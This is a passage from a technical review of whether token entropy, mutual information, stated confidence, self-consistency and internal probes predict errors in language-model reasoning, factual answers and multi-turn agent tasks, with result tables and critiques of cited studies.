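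Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.28 to 0.36, meaning that they tended to state more confidence when they should have stated less. However, according to the paper's description of the analysis, the entropy figure measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and does not directly measure how well it separates right from wrong responses. A model may have low entropy when it correctly declines to answer an unanswerable question, which lowers the AUROC even though the response is right.

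In a second test, which is closer to error detection, Mason and Anand simulated a reviewer who can check only some of the responses and replaces invented ones with a refusal. Without any checks, 75.8 percent of the responses were acceptable.

| Responses checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
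| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Checking a random 30 percent of the responses would raise accuracy to about 83 percent, so entropy helped considerably. But 9.8 percent of the responses were still wrong, down from 24.2 percent. If the reviewer corrected every error they checked, about 40 percent of the original errors were in responses that entropy ranked as safer.

The paper describes three types of response that entropy handles badly, including confident invention and refusal. In confident invention, a model writes a false but familiar-sounding statement with low entropy. Models trained heavily to decline questions can also write "I don't know" with very low entropy, so a refusal looks like a confident right answer. If the model could have answered the question, low entropy hides the failure. Better training in when to refuse would also make entropy a weaker test of whether a question has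 an answer.

Mason and Anand report that the signal reverses in the third case, questions about citations. A model can easily write a plausible author, year and title, while a real reference requires specific details that the model may predict with low confidence. Real citations then have higher entropy than invented ones, so a high-entropy alarm flags the real citations instead of the invented ones. Mason and Anand tested looking up the cited source as a remedy.

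The evidence for this reversal is thin. Only 25 of the 200 questions concerned invented citations, and the paper gives no separate entropy figures for them. Adding citation lookup raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points when the reviewer checked 30 percent of responses, but lowered it by 0.6 points when the reviewer checked 10 percent. The paper is also inconsistent about whether invented responses generally have higher or lower entropy. One figure shows low entropy for a familiar fact and higher entropy for inventions, but the caption of another gives lower entropy for invented responses.

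Mason and Anand argue that standard training ties entropy to correctness because a model computes its confidence and its token probabilities together. This shows only that entropy reflects the model's confidence, which can be misplaced. Their own proof about honesty illustrates this limit. Suppose a user asks what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. A model that sees only the question has the same output probabilities, and therefore the same entropy, whether or not the study exists. It cannot reliably answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't. Entropy can help only if the model has learned to be less certain about names and studies it has not encountered.

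### Reasoning that ignores the question

*RAGEN-2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the question. The failure develops over a whole training run, and entropy can stay stable throughout.

The researchers trained mainly Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and mathematics problems. Developers often monitor the entropy of the reasoning during such training, because a sharp fall can mean that the model has stopped exploring. This entropy measures how much the reasoning varies for the same question. It does not measure how much the reasoning changes from one question to another, which is what mutual information measures. If X is the question and Z is the reasoning,

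H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of the mutual information, I(X; Z), and the entropy for a given question, H(Z | X).

Suppose a model receives two equally common questions and can use four lines of reasoning, A to D. A healthy model uses A or B equally often for the first question and C or D equally often for the second. The total entropy of its reasoning is 2 bits, made up of 1 bit of entropy within each question and 1 bit of mutual information between question and reasoning. A collapsed model uses A or B equally often for both questions. Its entropy within each question is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero because its reasoning does not depend on the question.

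Real traces are too varied to count this way, so the researchers test whether each trace can be matched to its question. They compute the trace's probability under every question in a batch and check whether it is highest under its own. With 64 questions, completely generic reasoning would match about 1.6 percent of the time. Another version compares the trace's probability under its own question with its average probability under all the questions.

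Mutual information tracked performance better than entropy did. Across runs with different training settings, the rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for the best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy. *RAGEN-2* calls the negative sign misleading because developers tend to treat high entropy during training as healthy. A user who treats high entropy as a warning would expect a negative correlation, but this one is too weak to be useful. Even the best mutual-information measure accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in rank.

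Two Sokoban experiments show that entropy and mutual information can each fail to track success. In the first, two runs had similar entropies (2.02 and 1.87) but success rates of 21.1 and 11.0 percent. The more successful run had the higher mutual-information score (0.95 versus 0.73). In the second, the researchers kept only the best and worst attempts at each question for training. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, but the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

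The proposed cause is that some questions earn nearly the same reward on every attempt, so they do not teach the model which reasoning works. The other parts of the training objective, which limit how much the model changes and encourage variety regardless of the question, then have more influence. Training only on the questions with the most varied rewards raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9 to 28.9 percent under PPO, a common training algorithm. The gains on other tasks were mostly smaller, and a few results got worse.

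Mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high, so developers could use mutual information as an early warning during training. It is less suitable for judging a single answer, because reasoning can depend closely on the question and still contain an arithmetic error.

### Whether reinforcement learning weakens the signal

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's output distributions narrower. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), for example, found lower entropy at the first token of a response after GRPO than after supervised training. This is a concern partly because the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on confidence. A confident error therefore receives the same reward as a hesitant one.

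Training that lowers entropy makes it a worse predictor of failure only if right and wrong traces become harder to tell apart by their entropy. If training halves the entropy of every trace, their order stays the same and so does the AUROC. The overall average can also fall while the average for each group stays the same. If right traces average 0.3 bits and wrong ones 0.6, raising accuracy from 40 to 60 percent lowers the overall average from 0.48 to 0.42 bits. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the entropy of successful and failed traces separately.

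Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured this directly by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. They took the model's confidence to be the probability of its output, which is closely related to token entropy. They do not specify which kind of confidence they used for the three programming benchmarks at the bottom of the table.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
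|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% | 90.4% | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 29.2% | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% | 76.1% | 0.832 | 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% | 63.9% | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% | 32.0% | 0.634 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% | 27.8% | 0.659 | 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2% | 94.4% | 0.802 | 0.821 |

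The AUROC fell on four of the five mathematics benchmarks and rose on all three programming benchmarks. The mathematics average fell from 0.776 to 0.749. The paper prints the first average as 0.796, which does not match its own figures and makes the drop look larger. The changes on AIME are uncertain because the sets are small. Qwen3-8B had already been through reasoning training, so the experiment measures only the effect of further training.

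The level of confidence changed much more than the ranking. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. A threshold of 0.9 was slightly above the average before training. Afterwards it was about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so nearly every answer would pass, although the model got fewer than half of the problems right. Anyone using such a threshold would need to reset it after each round of training.

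Ma and colleagues also report that their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average, while calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Under the paper's formulas, overconfidence cannot exceed calibration error, yet it does in both pairs of figures. Ma and colleagues may have averaged only over the groups of answers where confidence was too high. If so, the rise does not necessarily mean more overconfidence overall.

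Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) make a second before-and-after comparison in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong responses. After training, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Rewarding high entropy during training reduced this effect, while rewarding low entropy made it worse. But they show the result only as a graph of the distributions, without an AUROC. The two groups could still be as easy to separate as before if the values within each group also moved closer together.

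Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a structural result of this kind of training. They state that, unless training also rewards entropy, a model can reach the highest accuracy only by putting all its probability on one correct trace. That claim is wrong when a question has several correct traces, because a model that divides its probability among them is also right every time. Training can also avoid severe sharpening. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its original level during training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose higher than it did when they let entropy fall.

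Training may also change how often models answer instead of refusing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained with stronger reinforcement learning attempted far more factual questions. If these models replace refusals with confident guesses, more of their errors will have low entropy, even if entropy's AUROC on mathematics hardly changes.

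Other studies found a stronger signal in reasoning-trained models. Sharma and Chopra's early-stopping signal appeared in three such models but not in Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama was probably guessing on most of the questions. In Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' study, the distilled DeepSeek model had a high coefficient on GSM8K, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had a higher one. The models compared also differ in size, training data and accuracy.

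One possible explanation is that training first makes a model's confidence a better predictor of correctness, then a worse one. If the model mostly guesses, its confidence is not a useful signal. Once it can solve some of the problems, its confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones, but further training may then raise confidence in both. This would explain the gains on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-8B started with low accuracy, but not the loss on AIME 2025, where it started equally low. The direct measurements so far suggest that training makes confidence slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in mathematics, with no general loss across tasks.

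### What entropy does in each type of failure

| Failure | What entropy does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model never settles on an answer | Token entropy stays high | Higher averages for wrong traces in many studies |
| The model settles early on a wrong path | Token entropy may rise at the mistake and then return to normal | Labelled traces from one small model |
| The model confidently invents a fact | Token entropy is low | Mason and Anand, without separate figures |
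| The model refuses a question it could answer | Token entropy is low, as for a confident right answer | Mason and Anand, without separate figures |
| The model invents a citation | Token entropy may be lower than for a real citation | 25 questions, without separate figures |
| Reasoning becomes a template | Entropy for a given question can stay high while mutual information falls | Training runs in *RAGEN-2* |
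| Training makes the model overconfident | Entropy falls for right and wrong answers | Rising output probabilities in two before-and-after studies |

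## How well the signals carry over to other tasks and models

People need error detectors for questions whose answers they have not checked, so they have to tune the detector on other questions with known answers, often from a different benchmark and sometimes for a different model. How much of the tuning still applies depends on what they use the detector's score for.

### Ranking, thresholds and accuracy estimates

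Suppose a model's right answers on task A have a mean token entropy close to 0.3 bits and its wrong answers close to 0.7. On task B, the figures are 0.8 and 1.2. Within each task, wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones, so a reviewer can check the highest-entropy answers first on both. A threshold of 0.5 bits separates right answers from wrong ones on task A but rejects every answer on task B. A formula fitted on task A to convert entropy into a probability of being right would estimate an accuracy near zero on task B, even if most answers there are right.

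An estimate of a task's accuracy can also be right when the ranking of its answers is useless. If a system gives every answer a 60 percent chance of being right, and 60 percent are right, the estimate for the whole task is exact but the AUROC is 0.5.

### Ranking across subjects

In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking on 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. The models chose an option without writing any reasoning, so the entropy covers only the one or two tokens of the answer. The researchers used a larger Mistral model to assess how much reasoning each question needs.

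| AUROC | Phi-4 | Mistral Small (24B) | Qwen (1.5B) | Qwen (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The researchers conclude that entropy predicts errors on knowledge questions but not on reasoning questions. They cite AUROCs of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics, both from Phi-4. For the larger Qwen model, however, the AUROC on mathematics was 0.73. In all four models, the AUROC was lower on questions that need many steps, but only by 0.05 to 0.10. The choice of model mattered more, and Mistral's AUROC on physics, chemistry and engineering was 0.44, which is below chance. The AUROC was lowest on law for Phi-4 and the smaller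 Qwen model, so calculation is not the only thing that weakens the signal.

These results also provide little evidence about reasoning traces. A model that has to answer a calculation question immediately may be guessing, and its entropy might be more informative if the model could work through the problem first.

### The same questions with and without reasoning

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy predicted errors much better on some datasets than on others when models answered directly. On TriviaQA, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.83 for Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, it scored 0.38 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Semantic entropy fell from 0.70 and 0.75 on TriviaQA to 0.46 and 0.51 on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, semantic entropy scored 0.53 and 0.47, and mean token entropy scored 0.55 for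 the smaller model.

The GSM8K result is probably due to the models answering without reasoning first. They seem to have solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems this way, so the AUROC depends on a few dozen right answers, some of them lucky. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for mean token entropy when Qwen3-4B solved GSM8K problems step by step. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the gap between 0.43 and 0.81 is too large to ignore. A detector tested with one kind of prompt should be tested again with another, even for the same model and questions.

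Low accuracy may also explain why the AUROC for some very small models fell to near chance between GSM8K and ProntoQA in Grünefeld and colleagues' experiments. In other cases, the relationship between the signal and the errors may change. Weights fitted to attention features carried over poorly between image benchmarks, and Mason and Anand report that the expected relationship between entropy and errors is reversed on citation questions.

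### Puzzles with altered rules

Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules test whether entropy still predicts failure when patterns a model has learned lead it to the wrong answer. In *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), models read the commentary on a soccer shootout and named the winner. Each side takes five shots, and finding the winner requires only counting, even in versions where a miss scores the point, the lowest score wins, or the players shoot a net at a ball.

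The researchers recorded average token entropy for six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones. Combinations of model and rules with higher entropy also had lower accuracy, though this relationship was weaker when the prompt included three solved examples. The researchers show these results only as scatter plots, without correlation coefficients or AUROCs. Differences between the six models could also explain why combinations with higher entropy had lower accuracy, if the weaker models have higher entropy on everything.

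Errors were rare as well. In the main zero-shot test, GPT-4o mini got at least 91 of 100 games right under each set of rules, so an average over its wrong answers for any one set covers at most nine games. Albright and colleagues suggest that their "expensive" group of models did badly because these models were less confident, but none of the six models in the entropy experiment came from that group. The study therefore gives some evidence that the direction of the signal stays the same when the rules change, but it doesn't measure the signal's strength.

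### Thresholds across models and prompts

A fixed threshold carries over only if both the ranking and the level of entropy stay the same. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured the entropy of the first output token in three models on three benchmarks, with 200 questions for each pairing of model and benchmark. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step. The table gives the averages for GSM8K.

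| Model | Entropy, direct | Accuracy, direct | Entropy, step by step | Accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.39 bits | 11.0% | 0.37 bits | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.57 bits | 19.0% | 4.53 bits | 79.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.67 bits | 15.5% | 2.21 bits | 41.5% |

With step-by-step prompts, a threshold of 1 bit would accept an answer with Mistral's average entropy and reject one with Llama's, although Llama was right far more often. Switching to these prompts raised accuracy in all three models, but entropy fell in one and rose in the other two.

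The other two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and AQUA-RAT (algebra problems), were multiple-choice. On ARC-Challenge, step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy in all three models, yet entropy again fell in Mistral and rose in the others. If lower entropy meant higher accuracy, the two would move in opposite directions. They did so in five of the nine model-benchmark combinations, about as often as expected by chance. The Qwen figures are less certain because some baseline entropy records are missing.

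First-token entropy depends heavily on the last words of the prompt, and Vera reports that it predicted success on individual questions only weakly. But averages over a whole response also differ between models. In Sharma and Chopra's GPQA experiments, right answers from GPT OSS 20B averaged 0.88 bits, while wrong answers from Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.26 bits. A threshold of 0.88 bits would therefore accept the typical wrong answer from Llama.

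One remedy is to set the threshold by rank, for example by flagging the 30 percent of answers with the highest entropy on each task. This needs no labelled answers and corrects for a shift in entropy that affects every answer equally, but it does not show how many of the flagged answers are wrong.

### How the failure rate changes the value of an alarm

A detector that works equally well on two tasks can still be much less useful on the one where failures are rarer. Suppose it catches 70 percent of failures and also flags 30 percent of correct answers. If 300 of 1,000 answers fail, it flags 210 failures and 210 correct answers, so its precision is 50 percent. If only 50 fail, it flags 35 failures and 285 correct answers, and its precision is about 11 percent. Precision drops by the same amount when a model that fails on 30 percent of questions is replaced by one that fails on 5 percent.

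This detector is acceptable by the standards of the field. If entropy is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, its AUROC is about 0.77, the same as for the larger Qwen model on MMLU-Pro. Raising the threshold would restore 50 percent precision on the second task, but the detector would then catch only about 2.5 percent of the failures.

### Estimating accuracy on a new benchmark

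Sychev and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best calibrated entropy scores of the four models, although the 72-billion-parameter model's scores ranked its answers better. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on multiple-choice questions and uses the probability of the most likely answer instead of entropy.

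Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried to correct for this by learning the conversion from entropy to accuracy. They computed token entropy from the top 20 log probabilities, without rescaling, and summarised each response by an entropy profile. The main version has ten statistics: the maximum, mean, standard deviation, five percentiles, and two measures of the distribution's shape. A classifier trained on benchmarks with known answers turned each profile into a probability that the response was right. They then estimated accuracy on another benchmark by averaging these probabilities over its responses. For example, three responses with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an estimate of 60 percent.

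The ten benchmarks cover school arithmetic (GSM8K, SVAMP and GSM-Symbolic), competition mathematics (MATH, OlympiadBench and LiveMathBench), and more advanced mathematics and science (TheoremQA, SciBench, MatSciBench and GPQA). The researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write their own answers. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 97 percent of a sample of 300.

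They trained a classifier on each of the 385 combinations of one to four benchmarks and tested it on the remaining ones. They repeated this for nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The errors in the table are the average differences between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The rank correlation measures how well the estimates rank the eight unseen benchmarks by difficulty.

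| Model | Error, one training benchmark (median) | Error, GSM8K and OlympiadBench | Rank correlation, GSM8K and OlympiadBench | Error, nine training benchmarks (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20 | 3 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 24 | 6 | 0.96 | 8 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 20 | 7 | 0.96 | 8 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 21 | 8 | 0.95 | 8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 27 | 12 | 0.76 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 26 | 9 | 0.94 | 13 |
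| Gemma 3 (12B) | 23 | 8 | 0.92 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23 | 7 | 0.95 | 10 |
| GPT OSS (20B) | 22 | 15 | 0.90 | 20 |

With eight benchmarks, a rank correlation of 0.95 means the order is perfect except for two swaps between neighbours. Most of the estimates are therefore good enough to identify the subjects on which a model is least accurate. An average error of 8 points may be too large to detect a drop in accuracy from 80 to 75 percent. The researchers recommend the method mainly for deciding which subjects to examine first.

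The choice of training benchmarks mattered much more than the choice of classifier. GSM8K and OlympiadBench, one easy and one hard, were the best pair, with a median error of 8.7 points across models. The best set of four was hardly better, at 8.6. The worst pair, GPQA and LiveMathBench, had an error of 25.9 points. Adding MatSciBench and SciBench to that pair gave the worst set of four, at 19.1 points, compared with 12.9 for OlympiadBench alone. All four are hard for these models, so the training data contains few low-entropy responses that are right. The classifier is then inaccurate on easy benchmarks, where such responses are common. Training only on easy benchmarks causes the opposite problem. The errors were smallest when the models got roughly 40 to 70 percent of the training questions right.

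Predictions for Qwen3-8B and GPT OSS 20B remained poor even with more training data. With nine training benchmarks, the predictions for GPT OSS ranked the benchmarks almost perfectly (correlation 0.96), but the median error on the held-out benchmark was still 20 points. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro attribute Qwen3-8B's results to a weaker link between entropy and correctness. On MATH, mean token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.57 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.88 for Qwen3-4B. A result for one model may therefore not hold even for a larger model from the same family.

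The limit of 2,048 tokens per response may have contributed, since Qwen3-8B and GPT OSS can both write much longer traces. A response that stops at the limit usually has no final answer and counts as wrong, whatever its entropy. But Qwen3-4B did well under the same limit, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation unless Qwen3-4B's responses were shorter.

Length probably accounts for part of the method's success, too. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.56 on MATH, while total entropy had 0.89, so the extra information must come from length. Similarly, when estimating accuracy, a classifier using only total entropy was off by 6 points for Llama, compared with 28 for one using only the mean. The ten-statistic profile leaves out total entropy but includes the maximum, which also tends to rise with length. No baseline uses token count alone, so it is unclear how much of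 the transfer depends on entropy.

Some of the unseen benchmarks are also similar to the training ones. GSM-Symbolic consists of altered GSM8K problems, and SVAMP, like GSM8K, contains school arithmetic problems. The results support transfer only within mathematics and science.

### Tasks with tools and many turns

An agent, a model that acts through tools over many turns, can fail for reasons that its token probabilities do not reflect. If a search tool returns an outdated page, for example, the agent may copy the wrong fact with very low entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can predict its own failure during a task by asking it at each step for the probability that it would succeed. The study did not measure token entropy, so its results are only indirect evidence about how well entropy predicts failure.

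This stated confidence was compared with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The first task was HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching for documents in up to six steps. The second was ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore.

| Task and model | Success rate | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|
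| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.29 | 0.77 |

The difference on HotpotQA was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly the better predictor, and Llama tended to state more confidence in attempts that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested only on HotpotQA, where its stated confidence ranked attempts better than the step count did. But it was more overconfident than Qwen2.5-32B, even though it solved more of the questions.

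The step count predicts failure well on ALFWorld because successful attempts end early and failing ones continue, so an agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. But the AUROC pools all steps, and the count cannot rank attempts at the same step because it is identical for all of them. Comparing stated confidence or entropy at a fixed step would show whether either adds information beyond the step count, just as controlling for length does for reasoning traces.

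Confidence also drifted within each attempt. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's average estimate was 12 points below the actual success rate over the first ten steps and 42 points above it over the last ten. An average over all steps hides much of this change, and a fixed confidence threshold would be too strict early on and too lenient later. In all four combinations of task and model, the model was overconfident in the later steps.

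Labelled examples corrected the average level of confidence but did not improve the ranking. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled attempts improved calibration in about three quarters of the trials. In the ALFWorld test with Llama, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001 by giving nearly every step the same estimated chance of success, 11 percent. That figure is the average success rate when each attempt is counted once for every step it contains. Because the estimate is nearly the same for every step, it cannot identify which attempts will fail.

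A warning would also have to come early. In attempts that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. The models' average confidence in that first mistaken action was above 84 percent. In about six out of ten of these attempts, the agent later got back to a point where the remaining task was no longer than it had been before the error. Yet no more than one in ten succeeded, because the recovery had used too many steps.

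### Results by task type

Nearly all of the entropy results in the table come from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, released by the end of 2025. The exceptions are the OpenAI and Google models tested on the soccer puzzles, and most of those models are also old or small.

| Task | Signal | Models | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science with written reasoning | Entropy profile | Nine models, 3–20B | Accuracy estimates off by 3 to 15 points after training on one easy and one hard benchmark | Good for small models, but without a length baseline |
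| Multiple-choice questions, answered directly | Entropy of the answer tokens | Phi-4, Mistral and two Qwen models, 1.5–72B | AUROC 0.52 to 0.77, lower when questions need more reasoning | Moderate: many questions, but no reasoning traces |
| Trivia, answered directly | Mean token entropy and semantic entropy | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | AUROC 0.69 to 0.83 | Moderate: many questions, two small models |
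| School mathematics, answered directly | Mean token entropy and semantic entropy | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | AUROC 0.38 to 0.51 | Weak: very few right answers |
| Programming, answered directly | Semantic entropy | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | AUROC 0.47 to 0.53 | Weak: small benchmark, two small models |
| Puzzles with altered rules | Average token entropy | Six OpenAI and Google models | Often higher for wrong answers | Weak: few errors and no coefficients |
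| Mathematics and science, before the answer begins | First-token entropy | Three older models, 7–8B | Level varies widely with model and prompt | Good evidence against a shared threshold, weak on ranking |
| Tools and many turns | Stated confidence | Three open-weight models, 8–32B, and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Better or worse than a step count, depending on the task | Moderate for stated confidence, none for entropy |

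## Comparison with self-consistency, stated confidence and internal probes

Mean token entropy requires one trace and the model's output probabilities. Most other methods need more, such as additional traces, labelled examples or access to the model's internal states. These extra resources are worthwhile only if the methods detect more errors, and few studies compare methods using equal resources.

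### What each method needs

| Method | Input | Output | Cost per question | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities at each token | Average uncertainty about the next token | One trace | Log probabilities |
| Self-Certainty, DeepConf | Probabilities at each token | Confidence over the whole trace or parts of it | One trace | Log probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number | The model's own estimate, usually from 0 to 100 | One trace and a few tokens | Text only |
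| P(True) | The question and the model's answer | The probability that the model calls the answer true | One trace and a second pass | Log probabilities |
| Self-consistency | Final answers from several traces | The share that agree | Two or more traces | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | Entropy after grouping by meaning | Often five to ten answers, plus the grouping | Text and a way to compare meanings |
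| Hidden-state probe | The model's internal states | An estimated chance of being right | One trace, after training on labelled answers | Model weights |

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 for free-text answers. The method uses a language model to check whether two answers imply each other, and counts those that do as one.

Stated confidence takes the least compute of the methods that work through a text-only interface, but it can be almost useless in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, which gave its highest confidence to 97.7 percent of its answers and got 57.2 percent right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for its output entropy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is a much better predictor of whether a model will submit an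 answer than of whether the answer is right.

### Scores from a single trace

Self-Certainty and DeepConf use the same probabilities as token entropy. Self-Certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. DeepConf averages confidence over local stretches of the trace, so a short uncertain passage can affect the score of a long, mostly confident trace.

Braun and colleagues compared both with several other methods on their four benchmarks.

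| Method | Cost | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | One trace | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Self-Certainty | One trace | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf | One trace | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| P(True) | One trace and a second pass | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Feature-Gaps, trained on labelled answers | One trace | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
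| U-Space score | One trace | 0.711 | 0.693 |

Self-Certainty and DeepConf had no clear advantage over mean entropy. The researchers' own U-Space score performed best. It multiplies mean token entropy by a measure of doubt in the model's internal state.

To build this measure, they sort words that express doubt or certainty into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They take the model's hidden state two thirds of the way through its layers and estimate, for each word, which direction of change would make the model more likely to produce that word later. In each category, they average these directions over the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words. The four resulting directions define the U-Space, which can be built without labelled answers.

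At the marker that ends the reasoning, they measure how closely the hidden state aligns with the four directions and combine the results into one number, A. The final score is

S = A × H̄

where H̄ is the mean token entropy of the trace. If one trace has an entropy of 0.5 bits and an A of 1, its score is 0.5. Another trace with only 0.4 bits but an A of 2 scores 0.8 and therefore counts as more uncertain. The formula for A keeps it between about 0.6 and 2.6, so it can reverse the order of two traces only if their entropies differ by less than a factor of about four.

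Among traces of similar length, the U-Space score had a higher AUROC than mean entropy in all three models, by about 2 percentage points in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 and almost 6 in Magistral 1.1. In Magistral, A alone had an AUROC of 0.676, close to the full score's 0.683, so entropy contributed little there. The method requires access to the model's weights. At an AUROC of about 0.7, many errors still rank below right answers.

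Braun and colleagues also added the four directions to the models' hidden states, which could make a model hesitate over simple questions. The directions therefore affect how much doubt a model expresses, but only the AUROCs measure whether that doubt is justified.

### Agreement among samples

Sampling several traces takes more compute, but agreement between them can predict errors much better than any of these scores. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on GSM8K. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log probability, so it ranks answers in the same order as that mean and is closely related to mean token entropy.

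| Method | AUROC, Llama-3-8B | AUROC, GPT-4o | Calibration error, Llama-3-8B | Calibration error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.146 | 0.077 |
| Perplexity | 0.694 | Not available | 0.056 | Not available |
| Self-consistency | 0.891 | 0.824 | 0.054 | 0.031 |

For Llama, perplexity was almost as well calibrated as self-consistency but was much worse at ranking the answers. Both models are older and have no special reasoning training.

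Thoria and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models on GPQA Diamond. They sampled 15 answers per question from Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. Agreement among the answers had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for their token-level features from a single trace. Adding the features to agreement raised the PR-AUC by 0.026, 0.035 and 0.045 in the three models. The benchmark has only 198 questions, and the confidence intervals for all three gains include zero. But if a user is already sampling and the interface returns log probabilities, adding these features takes almost no extra computation.

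The comparison of 0.42 with 0.78 is between one trace and 15, so it does not show which method is better when both use the same amount of compute. A single-trace score can also reduce the compute needed to measure agreement by identifying questions that don't need more samples. Thoria and colleagues ranked the questions by single-trace confidence and skipped the extra sampling for the most confident ones. With Gemma, they could skip it for 30 percent of the questions without including any of the 20 that the majority vote got wrong. This would save about 28 percent of the tokens, since each of those questions still needs its first trace. With Qwen3.5-9B, the skipped 30 percent included 2 of 24 failures.

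These results depend on removing the text that follows the final answer. When that text was left in, skipping 20 percent of Gemma's questions kept only 65 percent of the failures in the sampled group, whereas skipping questions at random would keep about 80 percent. Thoria and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to Gemma's failures being committed and Qwen's being persistent, but a difference of two failures is too small to support this explanation.

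Althoubi found that entropy calculated over eight final answers was a much more consistent predictor than entropy calculated over the tokens of one answer. Answer entropy had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 in every model tested. The AUROC of token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks within a single model.

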